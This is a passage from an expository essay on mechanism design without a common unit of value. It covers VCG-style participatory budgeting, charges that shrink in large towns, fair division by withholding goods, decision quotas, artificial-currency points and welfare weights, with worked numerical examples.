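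These two rates have to fit together. A walker who goes east and then north climbs as much as one who goes north and then east, and similarly the total change in $U$ cannot depend on which coefficient rises first. This requires the cross-derivatives to be equal:

$$\frac{\partial \ln X_1}{\partial b_2} = \frac{\partial \ln X_2}{\partial b_1}.$$

The charges do not appear in this condition, so the organiser cannot use them to satisfy it.

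Write $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_f$ for the sums of all three voters' original coefficients for schools, parks and money. The original rule spends $X_j = 36A_j/A_f^2$ on good $j$. A voter's own coefficients in these sums are $b_1/(b_1+b_2)$, $b_2/(b_1+b_2)$ and $1/(b_1+b_2)$, and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \ln X_1}{\partial b_2} = \frac{1}{(b_1+b_2)^2}\left(\frac{2}{A_f} - \frac{b_1}{A_1}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial \ln X_2}{\partial b_1} = \frac{1}{(b_1+b_2)^2}\left(\frac{2}{A_f} - \frac{b_2}{A_2}\right).$$

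For voter 1, the first is about −0.054 and the second about 0.280. The term with $A_f$ is the effect of a higher tax, which benefits both goods equally, and the other term is the effect of the change in the split. If voter 1 comes to care more about parks, schools lose more from the change in the split than they gain from the tax. If she comes to care more about schools, parks lose much less from the change and end up with more money than before.

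The cross-derivatives are equal only if $b_1/A_1 = b_2/A_2$, meaning that the voter's favourite split is the same as the group's. This condition does not depend on the square root, because with logarithmic benefits a different $f$ changes only the term that the two derivatives share. With more goods, the same condition applies to every pair.

The difficulty disappears if there is only one good. The original rule then chooses nothing but the tax, and a voter who minds money less always pushes it up. In the logarithmic example, the organiser can set each voter's total bill so that

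$$\sqrt{t^* + P_i} = c_i + \frac{2}{S}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{a_{if}}\right),$$

where $S$ is the sum of the other voters' trade-off coefficients and $c_i$ depends only on their ballots. As a voter moves her reported coefficient away from the true one, in either direction, her utility falls, so honesty is a best choice. This charge still uses the coefficient from her own ballot, but each extra bit of tax she brings about now costs her exactly what it would be worth to someone with the coefficient she reports.

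## Why the payments shrink as the electorate grows

Even under the repaired rule, voter 1 owes 59 cents on top of her tax. Shops that share the cost of a car park might accept such a charge, but Wagner and Meir consider it unreasonable in a public vote. It resembles a fee for taking part, differs from voter to voter, and pays for none of the services on the ballot. However, they prove that the charges become negligible in a large enough town.

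### Spending per head

To compare towns of different sizes, we need to know how the benefit of public spending depends on the number of residents. So far it has depended only on total spending. Suppose there is one good and no initial budget, and a voter's utility is $(nt)^{1/4} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{t}$. Her favourite tax is $n$ dollars. She would ask for 3 dollars in a town of three people and 300,000 dollars in a town of 300,000, because every other resident matches each dollar she pays.

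Wagner and Meir avoid this absurd result by making the benefit depend on spending per head, $\theta_j(X_j/n)$ instead of $\theta_j(X_j)$. The same voter then wants a tax of 1 dollar in a town of any size. The organiser can still work out types from ballots. The factor $n$ disappears from the equations because an extra cent of tax now raises spending per head by one cent. In the three-voter example, dividing by $n$ inside a logarithm only subtracts a constant, so all the earlier figures stay the same.

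Spending per head is a sensible measure for schools, whose quality depends on the money available for each child. It is less suited to a flood wall, because the same wall protects ten people or ten thousand equally well. Wagner and Meir treat it as a simple benchmark. They concede that it may be implausible outside participatory budgeting, but add that charging people may be acceptable there.

### One voter among many

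Write $a_i$ for the list of voter $i$'s coefficients, $\bar a$ for the average list of all $n$ voters, and $\bar a_{-i}$ for the average without her. Let $V$ be the list $(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m, -f)$ at a given budget, so that a voter's utility is $a_i \cdot V$, the sum of her coefficients times these entries. Let $V^*$ be this list at the chosen budget and $V^{-i}$ the list at the budget the others would have chosen without her. Under the Clarke rule, her VCG payment is

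$$p_i = (n-1)\,\bar a_{-i} \cdot (V^{-i} - V^*).$$

The chosen budget is the best one for the average type $\bar a$, so $\bar a \cdot (V^{-i} - V^*)$ cannot be positive. Subtracting $n-1$ times this number from the right side therefore gives an upper bound:

$$p_i \le (n-1)(\bar a_{-i} - \bar a)\cdot(V^{-i} - V^*) = \frac{n-1}{n}\,(\bar a_{-i} - a_i)\cdot(V^{-i} - V^*).$$

The equality holds because her ballot moves the average by $1/n$ of the distance between her type and the average of the others. This factor of $1/n$ offsets the number of people she affects, leaving the difference between $V^{-i}$ and $V^*$. That difference goes to zero if the chosen budget changes continuously with the average type. If the budget changes smoothly, the difference is of order $1/n$, and so is her payment.

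The others' average utility is highest at their favourite budget and nearly flat close to it. One voter moves the town's budget a distance of order $1/n$ from that point, so the average loss is only of order $1/n^2$. Summed over the other $n-1$ people, the loss is of order $1/n$.

The table shows the original mechanism's charges when we copy the three voters 10, 100 and 1,000 times. The tax stays at 3.75 dollars.

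| Number of voters | Charge for type 1 (cents) | Charge for type 2 (cents) | Charge for type 3 (cents) | Total collected (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62 | 61 | 4.3 | 1.28 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| 300 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 3,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.81 |

The proof also covers the repaired mechanism, once we divide each voter's coefficients by her trade-off coefficient. Under that mechanism, voter 1's charge falls from 59 cents to 0.33 cents in a town of 300.

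The theorem assumes that the average type and the initial budget per head stay fixed as the town grows. Wagner and Meir see no reason why either should depend on the town's size. The theorem also assumes that all trade-off coefficients lie between two positive limits. Without an upper limit, the tax could fall from 3.75 dollars to 21 cents if just one of the 300 voters had a coefficient of 1,000.

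The average type must also have only one favourite budget. If it had two very different favourites, one ballot could switch the town's choice from one to the other, and the charge for doing so need not shrink. The same can happen when there are only a few options. Suppose 300 neighbours vote on the vacant lot, 100 of them, like Ruth, value the playground at 40 dollars more than the garden, and the playground leads by 5 dollars in total. Without any one of those 100, the garden would win by 35 dollars, so each of them would have to pay 35 dollars, however many neighbours there were.

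### How much a lie can still gain

Under Wagner and Meir's original rule, the most a voter can gain by lying is the discount she gets from overstating her trade-off coefficient. This discount is never larger than her VCG payment under the lie. If the organiser rejects ballots that imply a coefficient outside a fixed range, the theorem applies to false ballots too, so the gain is at most of order $1/n$. With three voters, voter 1 gained 5 cents by asking for a tax of 4.94 dollars instead of 6.25, but with 300 voters she would gain about 0.02 cents from the same lie.

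*The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (2016) calls a mechanism approximately truthful if no agent can gain more than a small amount $\delta$ in expected utility by lying, even if she knows everyone else's preferences. Wagner and Meir's original mechanism meets this definition in large towns.

Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, object that guarantees of this kind only limit how much each agent, considered separately, can gain by lying. Every agent might still do better by lying, and even a small fraction of liars may change the outcome substantially.

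This can happen in the budget vote. As the town grows, voter 1's influence on the budget shrinks as fast as her charge, so her most profitable lie stays about the same size. If the others are honest and she keeps her 70/30 split, she does best to ask for a tax of about 5 dollars. Suppose everyone keeps an honest split but asks for the tax that is best for her given the other ballots. In a large town of these three types, the tax then settles at about 3.03 dollars instead of 3.75, although no single voter gains more than a tiny amount by lying. Wagner and Meir do not consider this possibility, because they believe honesty is strictly best. The repaired mechanism is therefore worth using even where the charges are negligible.

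Nguyen and colleagues propose a stronger requirement, that in a large market honesty be a best choice for all agents at once with probability close to 1. They study how to assign bundles, such as course places, without money. Their mechanism rounds the number of agents reporting each type to a randomly placed grid, so any one report is unlikely to affect the result.

### Voters who act together

A group that makes up a fixed share of the town keeps its influence as the town grows, while each member's charge shrinks. If all 100 type 1 voters in a town of 300 agree to ask for a tax of 16 dollars under the repaired mechanism, keeping their usual 70/30 split, the tax rises from 4.05 to 6.31 dollars, close to the 6.25 they want. The schools' share of the budget rises from 46 to 50 percent. Each type 1 voter's charge rises from about 0.3 to 1.1 cents, but the agreement still leaves each of them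 better off by the equivalent of about 44 cents.

Wagner and Meir's defence against coalitions relies on each member having something to gain by breaking the agreement, but here that gain is only 0.8 cents. Loyalty to a neighbourhood group or a party could easily outweigh it.

*Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) shows that if a mechanism needed stronger protection against coalitions, people's contributions could depend only on how much of the public good the group provides. This rules out charges that, like VCG payments, differ between voters according to their ballots.

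### Paying voters instead of charging them

Some towns may not want to charge voters any VCG payment, however small. For these towns, Wagner and Meir describe a version in which the organiser gives each voter a rebate at least as large as the highest VCG payment that voter could have owed given the other ballots, so nobody pays more than the tax. Each of these maximum payments is of order $1/n$, so the total cost of the rebates stays bounded as the town grows.

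Suppose the organiser accepts coefficients from 0.5 to 2, which correspond to taxes from 16 dollars down to 1 dollar. Suppose also that each rebate equals the highest possible payment. In the town of 300, a type-1 voter ends up with about 2.2 cents, and the town pays out about 5.50 dollars in total.

Before it is converted into dollars, the rebate does not depend on the voter's own ballot, and Wagner and Meir conclude that it preserves truthfulness. But they convert it by dividing by the coefficient she reports, so she gains by *understating* that coefficient. If voter 1 asks for a tax of 16 dollars, her net rebate rises from 2.2 to 3.0 cents, and the budget also moves slightly in her favour. Voters of the other two types gain from the same lie. If everyone told it, the tax would be 16 dollars instead of 3.75.

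The repaired mechanism avoids this because its conversion into dollars does not use a voter's reported coefficient. The organiser can therefore add a rebate calculated only from the other voters' ballots, and honesty remains a best choice. Nobody pays extra, and the total cost is still bounded.

The town must still find money for the rebates. Returning VCG payments without running a deficit is harder, and Wagner and Meir remark that when the options are discrete, methods that do this can return only part of the surplus. Guo (2026) shows in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* that for a yes-or-no project, the unreturned part can become negligible. With quasi-linear agents, his mechanism guarantees a share of the highest possible total utility that approaches 100 percent as the group grows. The best earlier guarantee for arbitrary values approached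 only half.

An agent's refund cannot depend on her own report, so Guo's mechanism has to estimate from the other reports how far the total falls short of the project's cost. It replaces her report with values drawn from the others, then estimates the error of that estimate, then the error of the correction, and so on. A small surcharge covers the remaining error. Convergence may be very slow, because the guaranteed loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\log\log n$, and $\log\log n$ is only about 3 for the population of the world.

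### Favouring some budgets

An organiser may want to favour a budget she considers fair. For a given tax, Wagner and Meir suggest the split that makes the worst-off type of voter as well off as possible. When spending on every good has the same benefit function, this split is equal.

Phantom voters, imaginary people who want the favoured split and have no view about the tax, introduce the bias. With as many phantoms as real voters, the original mechanism's split in the three-voter example moves from 40/60 to 45/55, while the tax stays at 3.75 dollars. The charges still shrink as the town grows, provided the biased choice changes smoothly with the average type.

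A large flat bonus for a set of favoured budgets makes many different averages lead to the same budget, so some lies change nothing and honesty is no longer strictly best. Wagner and Meir prove that phantom voters avoid this as long as the bias changes smoothly with the tax.

Neither kind of bias removes the fault in the original mechanism, because the charge still contains the voter's reported trade-off coefficient.

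### Separate contributions to a public good

*Dominant Strategy Implementation in a Large Population Public Goods Game* (Lahkar and Mukherjee, 2020) models a population so large that no single report affects the whole, but each agent makes her own contribution of money or effort. Everyone gets the same benefit from the average contribution, and only the cost of contributing is private. The planner knows the benefit function and all the possible cost functions, but not which agent has which cost function.

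Suppose the benefit of an average contribution $A$ is $16\ln(1+A)$, and contributing $x$ costs each agent in half the population $x^2/2$ and each agent in the other half $x^2$. The planner assigns efficient contributions of 4 and 2, which average 3. At that average, one more unit is worth 4 to the population, so each agent receives 4 for every unit she contributes above the average, or pays 4 for every unit below it.

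| | Low-cost agent | High-cost agent |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 4 | 2 |
| Cost of contributing | 8 | 4 |
| Transfer received | 4 | −4 |
| Payoff if honest | 18.2 | 14.2 |
| Payoff from claiming the other type | 16.2 | 10.2 |

The transfers sum to zero, no agent has a negative payoff, and truthful reporting is strictly best. In Lahkar and Mukherjee's formula, each unit of transfer adds exactly one unit to an agent's payoff, so her utility is quasi-linear in the transfer, even though they write that they do not require quasi-linear preferences.

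Honesty is strictly best here because an agent's report determines her own contribution and transfer, even though it has no effect on the average. A ballot in the budget vote has no such individual effect, since everyone gets the same services and pays the same tax. The larger the town, the less a voter's ballot affects her, and with infinitely many voters she would have no reason either to lie or to be honest.

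## Charging in withheld goods or points instead of money

An organiser who divides computing time among teams in a company, or donations among food banks, usually cannot charge them money but can withhold some of the goods. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) uses this to build a truthful mechanism, whose charges are VCG payments in a different form.

Their *partial allocation mechanism* applies to goods that can be split into any quantities. Each agent reports a utility function $v_i$, which depends only on the bundle she gets. The organiser finds the division $x^*$ that maximizes the product of everyone's utilities, known as the *proportionally fair* division. For each agent $i$, she also finds the division $x^{-i}$ that would maximize the product of the others' utilities if agent $i$ were absent. Write $P_i(x)$ for the product of the utilities that everyone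 except agent $i$ gets from a division $x$. Agent $i$ gets only a fraction $f_i$ of everything in her share:

$$f_i = \frac{P_i(x^*)}{P_i(x^{-i})}.$$

The fraction cannot exceed 1, because without her the others could still get what $x^*$ gives them. The organiser throws the rest away or gives it to someone outside the group.

Suppose Ruth and Omar are dividing 100 kilos of apples and 100 kilos of pears. A kilo of apples is worth 2 kilos of pears to Ruth and 4 to Omar. The product of their values is largest when Ruth gets all the pears and 25 kilos of apples, and Omar gets the other 75 kilos of apples. Measured in kilos of pears, Omar's share is worth 300 to him, and he could have had 500 without Ruth, so she keeps 60 percent of her share. Ruth's share is worth 150 to her, and she could have had 300 without Omar, so he keeps half of his.

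If the organiser withheld nothing, Ruth could gain by exaggerating how much she likes apples:

| | Honest report | Ruth claims apples are worth 3 times as much as pears |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's share before withholding | 25 kg apples, 100 kg pears | 33.3 kg apples, 100 kg pears |
| Its true worth to her, in kg of pears | 150 | 166.7 |
| Fraction she keeps | 60% | 53.3% |
| True worth of what she keeps | 90 | 88.9 |

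*Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) uses the same preferences to show that an agent can gain up to 17 percent by lying under the product rule alone. Ruth would gain that much by claiming that apples are worth almost four times as much as pears.

### Why a withheld share works as a payment

Taking the logarithm of what agent $i$ ends up with gives

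$$\log v_i(f_i x^*) = \log v_i(x^*) + \sum_{k \neq i} \log v_k(x^*) - \sum_{k \neq i} \log v_k(x^{-i}).$$

This is the VCG equation for an honest agent's utility under the Clarke rule, with the logarithms of the utilities as the values. Maximizing the product also maximizes the sum of these logarithms, so the usual proof applies. A higher logarithm means a higher utility, so reporting honestly is a best choice whatever the others report.

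The equation relies on one premise, that utility scales in proportion to the share received:

$$v_i(f x) = f\, v_i(x).$$

This holds if an agent's utility is a sum of constant values per kilo, as it is for Ruth and Omar. It also holds for an agent that needs goods in fixed proportions, such as a computing job that uses a set amount of memory per processor. Withholding 40 percent of Ruth's share then reduces her utility by exactly 40 percent, in whatever unit she measures it. Multiplying all her values by ten would not change the division or the fractions withheld. The charge is automatically in her own unit. As Cole and colleagues point out, an organiser who charged money would also have to find out the scale of each agent's values.

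The organiser can give some agents more weight by raising their utilities to a higher power in the product. She has to set these weights herself, for the same reason that Mara could not choose her own rate for converting hours into euros.

The premise fails for someone who can use only a limited amount of a good. Suppose there are 100 kilos of apples, and Ruth can use 25 kilos before they rot, while Omar can use any amount. If Ruth is honest, the product rule gives her 25 kilos and Omar 75. Omar gets three quarters of what he would have had without her, so she keeps three quarters of her share, or 18.75 kilos. If she claims that she can use all the apples, the rule gives each of them 50 kilos, and she keeps half of that, which is the 25 kilos she can use. The organiser withholds only apples that she would have let rot. Zeng and colleagues include such limits in their simulations and list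 the gain from lying under partial allocation as zero. That figure seems right only if agents cannot overstate their limits.

The organiser can adjust for a utility that grows at a different rate if she knows the rate. If $v_i(fx) = g_i(f)\,v_i(x)$ for a known increasing function $g_i$, she lets agent $i$ keep a fraction $g_i^{-1}(f_i)$ of the agent's share instead of $f_i$. For example, if keeping a fraction $f$ of her share multiplied Ruth's utility by $\sqrt{f}$, and the formula gave a fraction of 60 percent, Ruth would keep 36 percent.

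### How much goes to waste

With a single good and $n$ equally weighted agents, the product rule gives everyone $1/n$. Without any one agent, each of the others would have had $1/(n-1)$, so everyone keeps the fraction

$$f = \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{n-1}.$$

This is 1/2 for two agents, 4/9 for three and 0.39 for ten, and falls towards $1/e$, or about 0.37. All of this waste is unnecessary because, with only one good, the reports do not affect the division. The organiser could hand out equal shares and nobody would have a reason to lie.

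No case is worse for an agent than this one-good case. If the proportionally fair division is replaced by any other, the agents' percentage changes in utility sum to at most zero. Removing one agent lowers her utility by 100 percent, so the others' percentage gains sum to at most 100 percent. The product of their utilities grows most if these gains are equal, as they are with one good. Every agent therefore keeps at least $1/e$ of her proportionally fair utility. Cole and colleagues also prove that if each unit of a good adds a fixed amount to an agent's utility, no agent prefers what another keeps to what she keeps.

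No truthful mechanism without payments can guarantee every agent more than $(n+1)/2n$ of her proportionally fair utility, which is 3/4 for two agents and close to 1/2 for many. Suppose there are a great many ordinary goods, worth 1 in total to each agent, and each agent also has a favourite good worth 1 to her. The proportionally fair division gives each agent her favourite and $1/n$ of the rest, worth $1 + 1/n$. If one agent claims to like all goods equally, the proportionally fair division gives her almost everything, which is worth about 2 to her. A mechanism that guarantees a fraction $\rho$ must then give her about $2\rho$ (the proof chooses the favourites so that she gets at least a fraction $\rho$ of hers). To be truthful, it must give every agent that much when they all report honestly. They cannot all have more than $1 + 1/n$, because the proportionally fair division is Pareto efficient,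 so $\rho$ is at most $(n+1)/2n$. For large groups, the best possible guarantee is known only to lie between 0.37 and 0.5.

In simulations with two agents and two goods, Zeng and colleagues found that the product rule handed out 57 percent of the goods, with the rest left over because demand was limited, while partial allocation handed out only 26 percent. They then trained a neural network to adjust the product rule. The adjusted rule handed out just as much and reduced the average gain from lying by almost 90 percent. Because some gain remains, honesty is only approximately a best choice, but very little is wasted.

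An exactly truthful mechanism can also waste much less if many agents compete for each good. Cole and colleagues propose a second mechanism for this case. Their motivating example was Czechoslovakia's privatisation in the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. The mechanism gives every agent one unit of play money and raises the prices of overdemanded goods until each agent can spend her whole unit on one good that offers her the best value. At a price of $p$ she gets $1/p$ of that good. If every good has a price of at least 9 in the proportionally fair division, every agent gets at least 90 percent of her utility from that division. When values and prices are expressed as logarithms, this is the same minimum-price mechanism that was used to sell the market stalls.

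### Quotas on strong preferences

In a vote between a playground and a garden, the organiser has no share to withhold. But if the same people face many decisions, the organiser can limit how often each person claims a strong preference. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) starts with an example of two people and a yes-or-no question. Each person's preference for yes over no is 2, 1, −1 or −2, all equally likely. The organiser wants to choose yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative, and to toss a coin if it is zero. If there is only one question, people with weak preferences will claim strong ones, so the best the organiser can do is hold a majority vote and toss a coin when the two disagree.

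Suppose Ruth and Omar face four such questions, and each must use each of the four numbers exactly once. Ruth's true preference is 2 on the first question and 1 on the second. If she has no idea where Omar will put his numbers, a report of 2 gets her a yes with probability 7/8, and a report of 1 with probability 5/8. Reporting honestly gives her an expected value of $2 \times 7/8 + 1 \times 5/8$, or 2.375, from the two questions. Swapping the two numbers would give her 2.125, and majority votes with coin tosses for ties would give her 2.25. Ruth can call one question important only by calling another less important, and this constraint takes the place of a payment.

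But the quota often makes full honesty impossible. Ruth's true preferences on four questions include each number exactly once only 9 percent of the time, and otherwise she has to lie on at least one. With $K$ questions, the share of questions on which she has to lie shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. In this example it is about 7 percent for 100 questions and 0.7 percent for 10,000.

Even when the quota fits, whether honesty is Ruth's best choice depends on what Omar reports. If she knows that he will report 2 on the first question and −1 on the second, she should swap her numbers. She then wins both questions for certain, while honesty would leave the second to a coin toss. The argument for honesty holds only if she has the same expectations about Omar's report on every question.

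Jackson and Sonnenschein's guarantee is therefore about equilibrium. For any target rule that is Pareto efficient on average, the linked decisions have an equilibrium in which everyone lies as little as the quota allows. As the number of decisions grows, every equilibrium gives each person close to her target utility per decision. A person who lies as little as possible also gets close to this target whatever the others do. With three or more people, this requires a safeguard against collusion. If a group's reports line up suspiciously with someone else's, the organiser replaces the group's reports with random ones. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, later corrected the definition of approximate truthfulness, whose bound on the number of lies was too tight.

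Quotas can work even where payments fail. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a buyer and a seller with private values cannot always make every worthwhile trade, even with payments, if both must be willing to take part and have reason to be honest. With quotas over many separate trades, they can make nearly all the worthwhile ones. But all these quota schemes require the organiser to know how often each person holds each preference, and preferences must be independent across people and decisions. Someone who feels strongly about most questions would have to lie about many of them to meet the quota.

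### Points

Points are more flexible than quotas because an agent can choose how much to spend on each decision. *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2021) shows how to convert any one-time mechanism with money into a repeated one with points. According to *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), the planner estimates how much money each user would spend over the whole period and gives her about that many points at the start.

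For example, suppose Ruth and Omar share a machine for 300 days, and each day its value to each of them is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. In a daily second-price auction with money, the price would average 1/3 and each would win half the time, so each would spend about 50 over the 300 days. The planner therefore gives each of them 50 points, perhaps with a few to spare. If Ruth exaggerates her values, she wins too many early days, including some when she hardly needs the machine, and runs out of points before the end.

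Over a long enough period, both the gains from lying and the loss of efficiency become negligible. They do not vanish, because chance may leave an honest agent with too few or too many points. The planner also needs to know how values are distributed to set the budgets. For planners who do not know this, *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) replaces points with occasional costly audits of agents' reports.

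### What makes a point valuable

Points have no use outside the mechanism, so on day 300, the last day, Ruth would bid all her remaining points even if she barely needed the machine. On day 100, a point is worth what it could get her later. With 200 days left, spending a little more today hardly changes how much each remaining point is worth to her. Her utility is therefore approximately quasi-linear, close to the value of the machine minus the points she spends times her own constant conversion rate.

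Unlike Mara, Ruth can safely choose this rate herself, because nobody uses it to calculate her bill. If she multiplies all her bids by ten, she still pays the full prices set by the others' bids, from a fixed budget.

A point can have an alternative use in the present as well as in the future. In *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026), buyers spread their credits over several items at once, and a lottery based on these credits assigns the items. A credit is valuable because a buyer who puts it on one item cannot put it on another. The mechanism always has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium achieves a constant-factor approximation for consumer surplus. A system can also keep points from becoming worthless on the last day by having no set end. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) contrasts budgets that people spend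 over a fixed period with "karma", which circulates among users in a closed loop that can run indefinitely.

The same idea works for goods that people share. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers research groups that repeatedly decide how to use a shared telescope, when any group can be excluded from the data. Each period, the groups use a truthful monetary mechanism with points in place of money, and each group divides its values by a fixed number chosen to make its budget last. This scaling strategy is an approximate equilibrium, even if groups can adjust their strategies as they go. No coalition could do much better by taking its proportional share of the telescope's time and deciding alone, though this guarantee weakens slowly as the number of groups grows. A simpler rule, which charges groups in proportion to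 their reports, gives a stronger guarantee against this, but it is not truthful even with money, and it has such an equilibrium only if groups can do no more than scale their values.

### Guarantees without known distributions

Some point-based mechanisms give weaker guarantees but work without knowledge of how values are distributed. Their guarantees are measured against each agent's *ideal utility*, which is what she would get from using the resource on her favourite days, up to her fair share of the time. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer (2019) show in *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market* that in repeated first-price auctions with credits, each agent can secure about half of her ideal utility whatever the others do. The American food-bank network Feeding America uses a system of this kind.

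A version with a minimum price makes the reason easy to see. Suppose three laboratories share an instrument for 300 days, each has 100 points, and a day costs at least 2 points. Two of the laboratories can together take at most 100 days. They cannot tell which days matter most to the third, so about two thirds of its best 100 days remain open. The third has enough points for 50 of these, which is half its ideal.

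This strategy is safe, but it may not be an equilibrium. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (Lin, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) offers a mechanism in which one simple strategy is both. In each round, an agent either bids one token or stays out, and she loses the token even if she does not win. The organiser chooses among the bidders with probabilities fixed in advance. If each agent bids only in the rounds she values most, up to her fair share, this is an equilibrium in the long run and gives everyone at least 63 percent of her ideal utility. An agent who bids this way still gets half if the others conspire against her.

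No mechanism can guarantee more than about 63 percent to everyone in a large group, because if each of $n$ agents needs the resource on a random $1/n$ of the days, nobody needs it on about 37 percent of days and several people need it on many others. *Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports the first significant improvement on the figure of one half for agents facing a conspiracy, using randomized strategies. Compared with the rule in *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025), no feasible allocation with the same quotas could raise all players' expected utility by more than about 15 percent, and none without quotas could raise it by more than about 28 percent.

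### Paying in time or work

Charging points wastes nothing, since the organiser can create as many as she likes, but an hour in a queue is a real loss to the person who waits. *Optimal Provision-After-Wait in Healthcare* (2013) treats waiting time at hospitals as a kind of price, but observes that "nobody benefits from one's waiting time". The model also assumes that the same function converts waiting time into lost utility for every patient. The organiser needed the same kind of knowledge when charges hurt some people more than others.

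Hartline and Roughgarden therefore judge such mechanisms by their *residual surplus*, which is the total value of the outcome minus all payments. By this measure, it may be better not to ask what people want. Suppose two people want one place in a course, and each values it at between 0 and 10 hours of her time, with every value equally likely. If the winner must queue for as long as the loser would have been willing to, she is on average 3.3 hours better off. A coin toss would give the place to someone who values it at 5 hours on average, without a queue. Now suppose each person values the place at 1 hour nine times out of ten and at 100 hours otherwise. The queue then leaves an average gain of 17.8 hours, and the coin toss only 10.9. Queuing is worthwhile when a few people need something far more than the rest. According to *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (2020), Hartline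 and Roughgarden conclude that the loss from burning payments is "relatively modest" under the best mechanism, which would not be the queue in the first example.

*Allocating Common-Value Goods* (2025), motivated by vaccines and lung transplants, adds that wasteful charges make people less willing to take part. *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025) shows that delaying delivery sorts people differently from making them queue. An hour in a queue takes an hour from everyone, so only those who want the good enough will stay. A delay that reduces everyone's enjoyment by a tenth works more like withholding a tenth of the good. If only one good is on offer and people have nothing to lose by accepting it, everyone would rank the possible combinations of delay and chance of getting it in the same way, so their choices could not reveal who wants it most.

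Work is a better charge than waiting because it can be useful, but it matters who benefits. Mara had to work 2 hours because Piet reported that option B was worth 40 euros to him. If he had reported 59 euros, option A would still have won, but she would have had to work almost 3 hours. If her work is repairing Piet's flat, he has a reason to exaggerate. The co-operative should therefore have her work for people who have no say in the decision, just as the organiser should give the withheld apples to someone other than Ruth and Omar.

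## What the mechanism maximizes when there is no common unit

Mara reports that she would work 3 hours to get option A, and Piet reports that he would pay 40 euros for option B. Even if both are honest, these reports don't show which of them has more to gain. A person's choices reveal only how she weighs one thing against another, such as a flat against money, and not whether she cares a great deal about both or hardly at all about either.

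Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution Through Markets*, study buyers and sellers who each have a private value for an object and a private value for a dollar. Suppose one family gets 1,000 units of benefit from a flat and 2 from each dollar, while another gets 250 from the flat and 0.5 from each dollar. Both would pay up to 500 dollars, and they would make the same choice at any price. In a supplement, Dworczak and colleagues prove that a truthful mechanism must treat two such families alike, with negligible exceptions. Let $r$ be the most a family would pay, $x$ its chance of getting the flat and $t$ its expected payment, and write $r'$, $x'$ and $t'$ for another family. If neither gains by imitating the other, then

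$$rx - t \ge rx' - t' \quad\text{and}\quad r'x' - t' \ge r'x - t.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(r-r')(x-x') \ge 0$, so a family that would pay more never has a smaller chance. If two families with the same $r$ had different chances, the chance would have to jump at that value of $r$. Because the chance never falls as $r$ rises and never exceeds 1, it can jump at only countably many values of $r$.

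An organiser who wants to add up benefits therefore has to supply the missing comparison herself by choosing *welfare weights*. A welfare weight is the factor by which she multiplies one person's reported value before adding it to the others'. Giving everyone a weight of 1 is also a choice of weights. When values are in dollars, as Dworczak explains in *Inequality and Market Design*, the weight is the social value of giving that person one more dollar. Brekke (1993), in *Do Cost-Benefit Analyses favour Environmentalists?*, splits this weight into two parts, neither of which anyone can observe: how much a dollar adds to the person's well-being, and how much that person's well-being adds to the welfare of society.

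### Three ways to add up the same ballots

The choice of weights changes the result of the three-voter budget vote. The organiser cannot tell the scale of a voter's coefficients from her ballot, so he or she has to choose a scale for each voter before adding across voters. *Strategy-proof Participatory Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* makes each voter's coefficients for the public goods add up to 1. The repaired mechanism sets her coefficient for money to 1. The organiser could also set her coefficient for parks to 1.

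Write $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_f$ for the three voters' total coefficients for schools, parks and money. With logarithmic benefits and a square root for the harm from paying, the best split is in the ratio of $A_1$ to $A_2$, and the best tax satisfies

$$\sqrt{t} = \frac{2(A_1+A_2)}{A_f}.$$

Each of the first four rows below lists the coefficients for schools, parks and money, in that order:

| | Public goods add up to 1 | Money set to 1 | Parks set to 1 |
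|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.875, 0.375, 1 | 2.33, 1, 2.67 |
| Voter 2 | 0, 1, 1.3 | 0, 0.77, 1 | 0, 1, 1.3 |
| Voter 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Total | 1.2, 1.8, 3.1 | 1.375, 1.64, 3 | 3.33, 3, 5.97 |
| Tax in dollars | 3.75 | 4.05 | 4.51 |
| Schools/parks split | 40/60 | 46/54 | 53/47 |

Voter 1 wants a tax of 6.25 dollars and a 70/30 split. Moving from the first scale to the second brings the budget closer to her favourite because her coefficient on money is the lowest. Dividing by 0.8 increases all her numbers by a quarter, while dividing by 1.3 shrinks voter 2's. Voter 1 also cares least about parks, so using parks as the unit helps her even more.

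Of these three totals, only the one with money set to 1 can be part of a truthful mechanism. The first total is the second with the voters weighted by 0.8, 1.3 and 1, and those weights come from their own ballots. With two or more goods, no system of charges can make that rule truthful. The total with parks set to 1 fails the same test, which requires two cross-derivatives to be equal. For voter 1, they are about −0.47 and 0.42.

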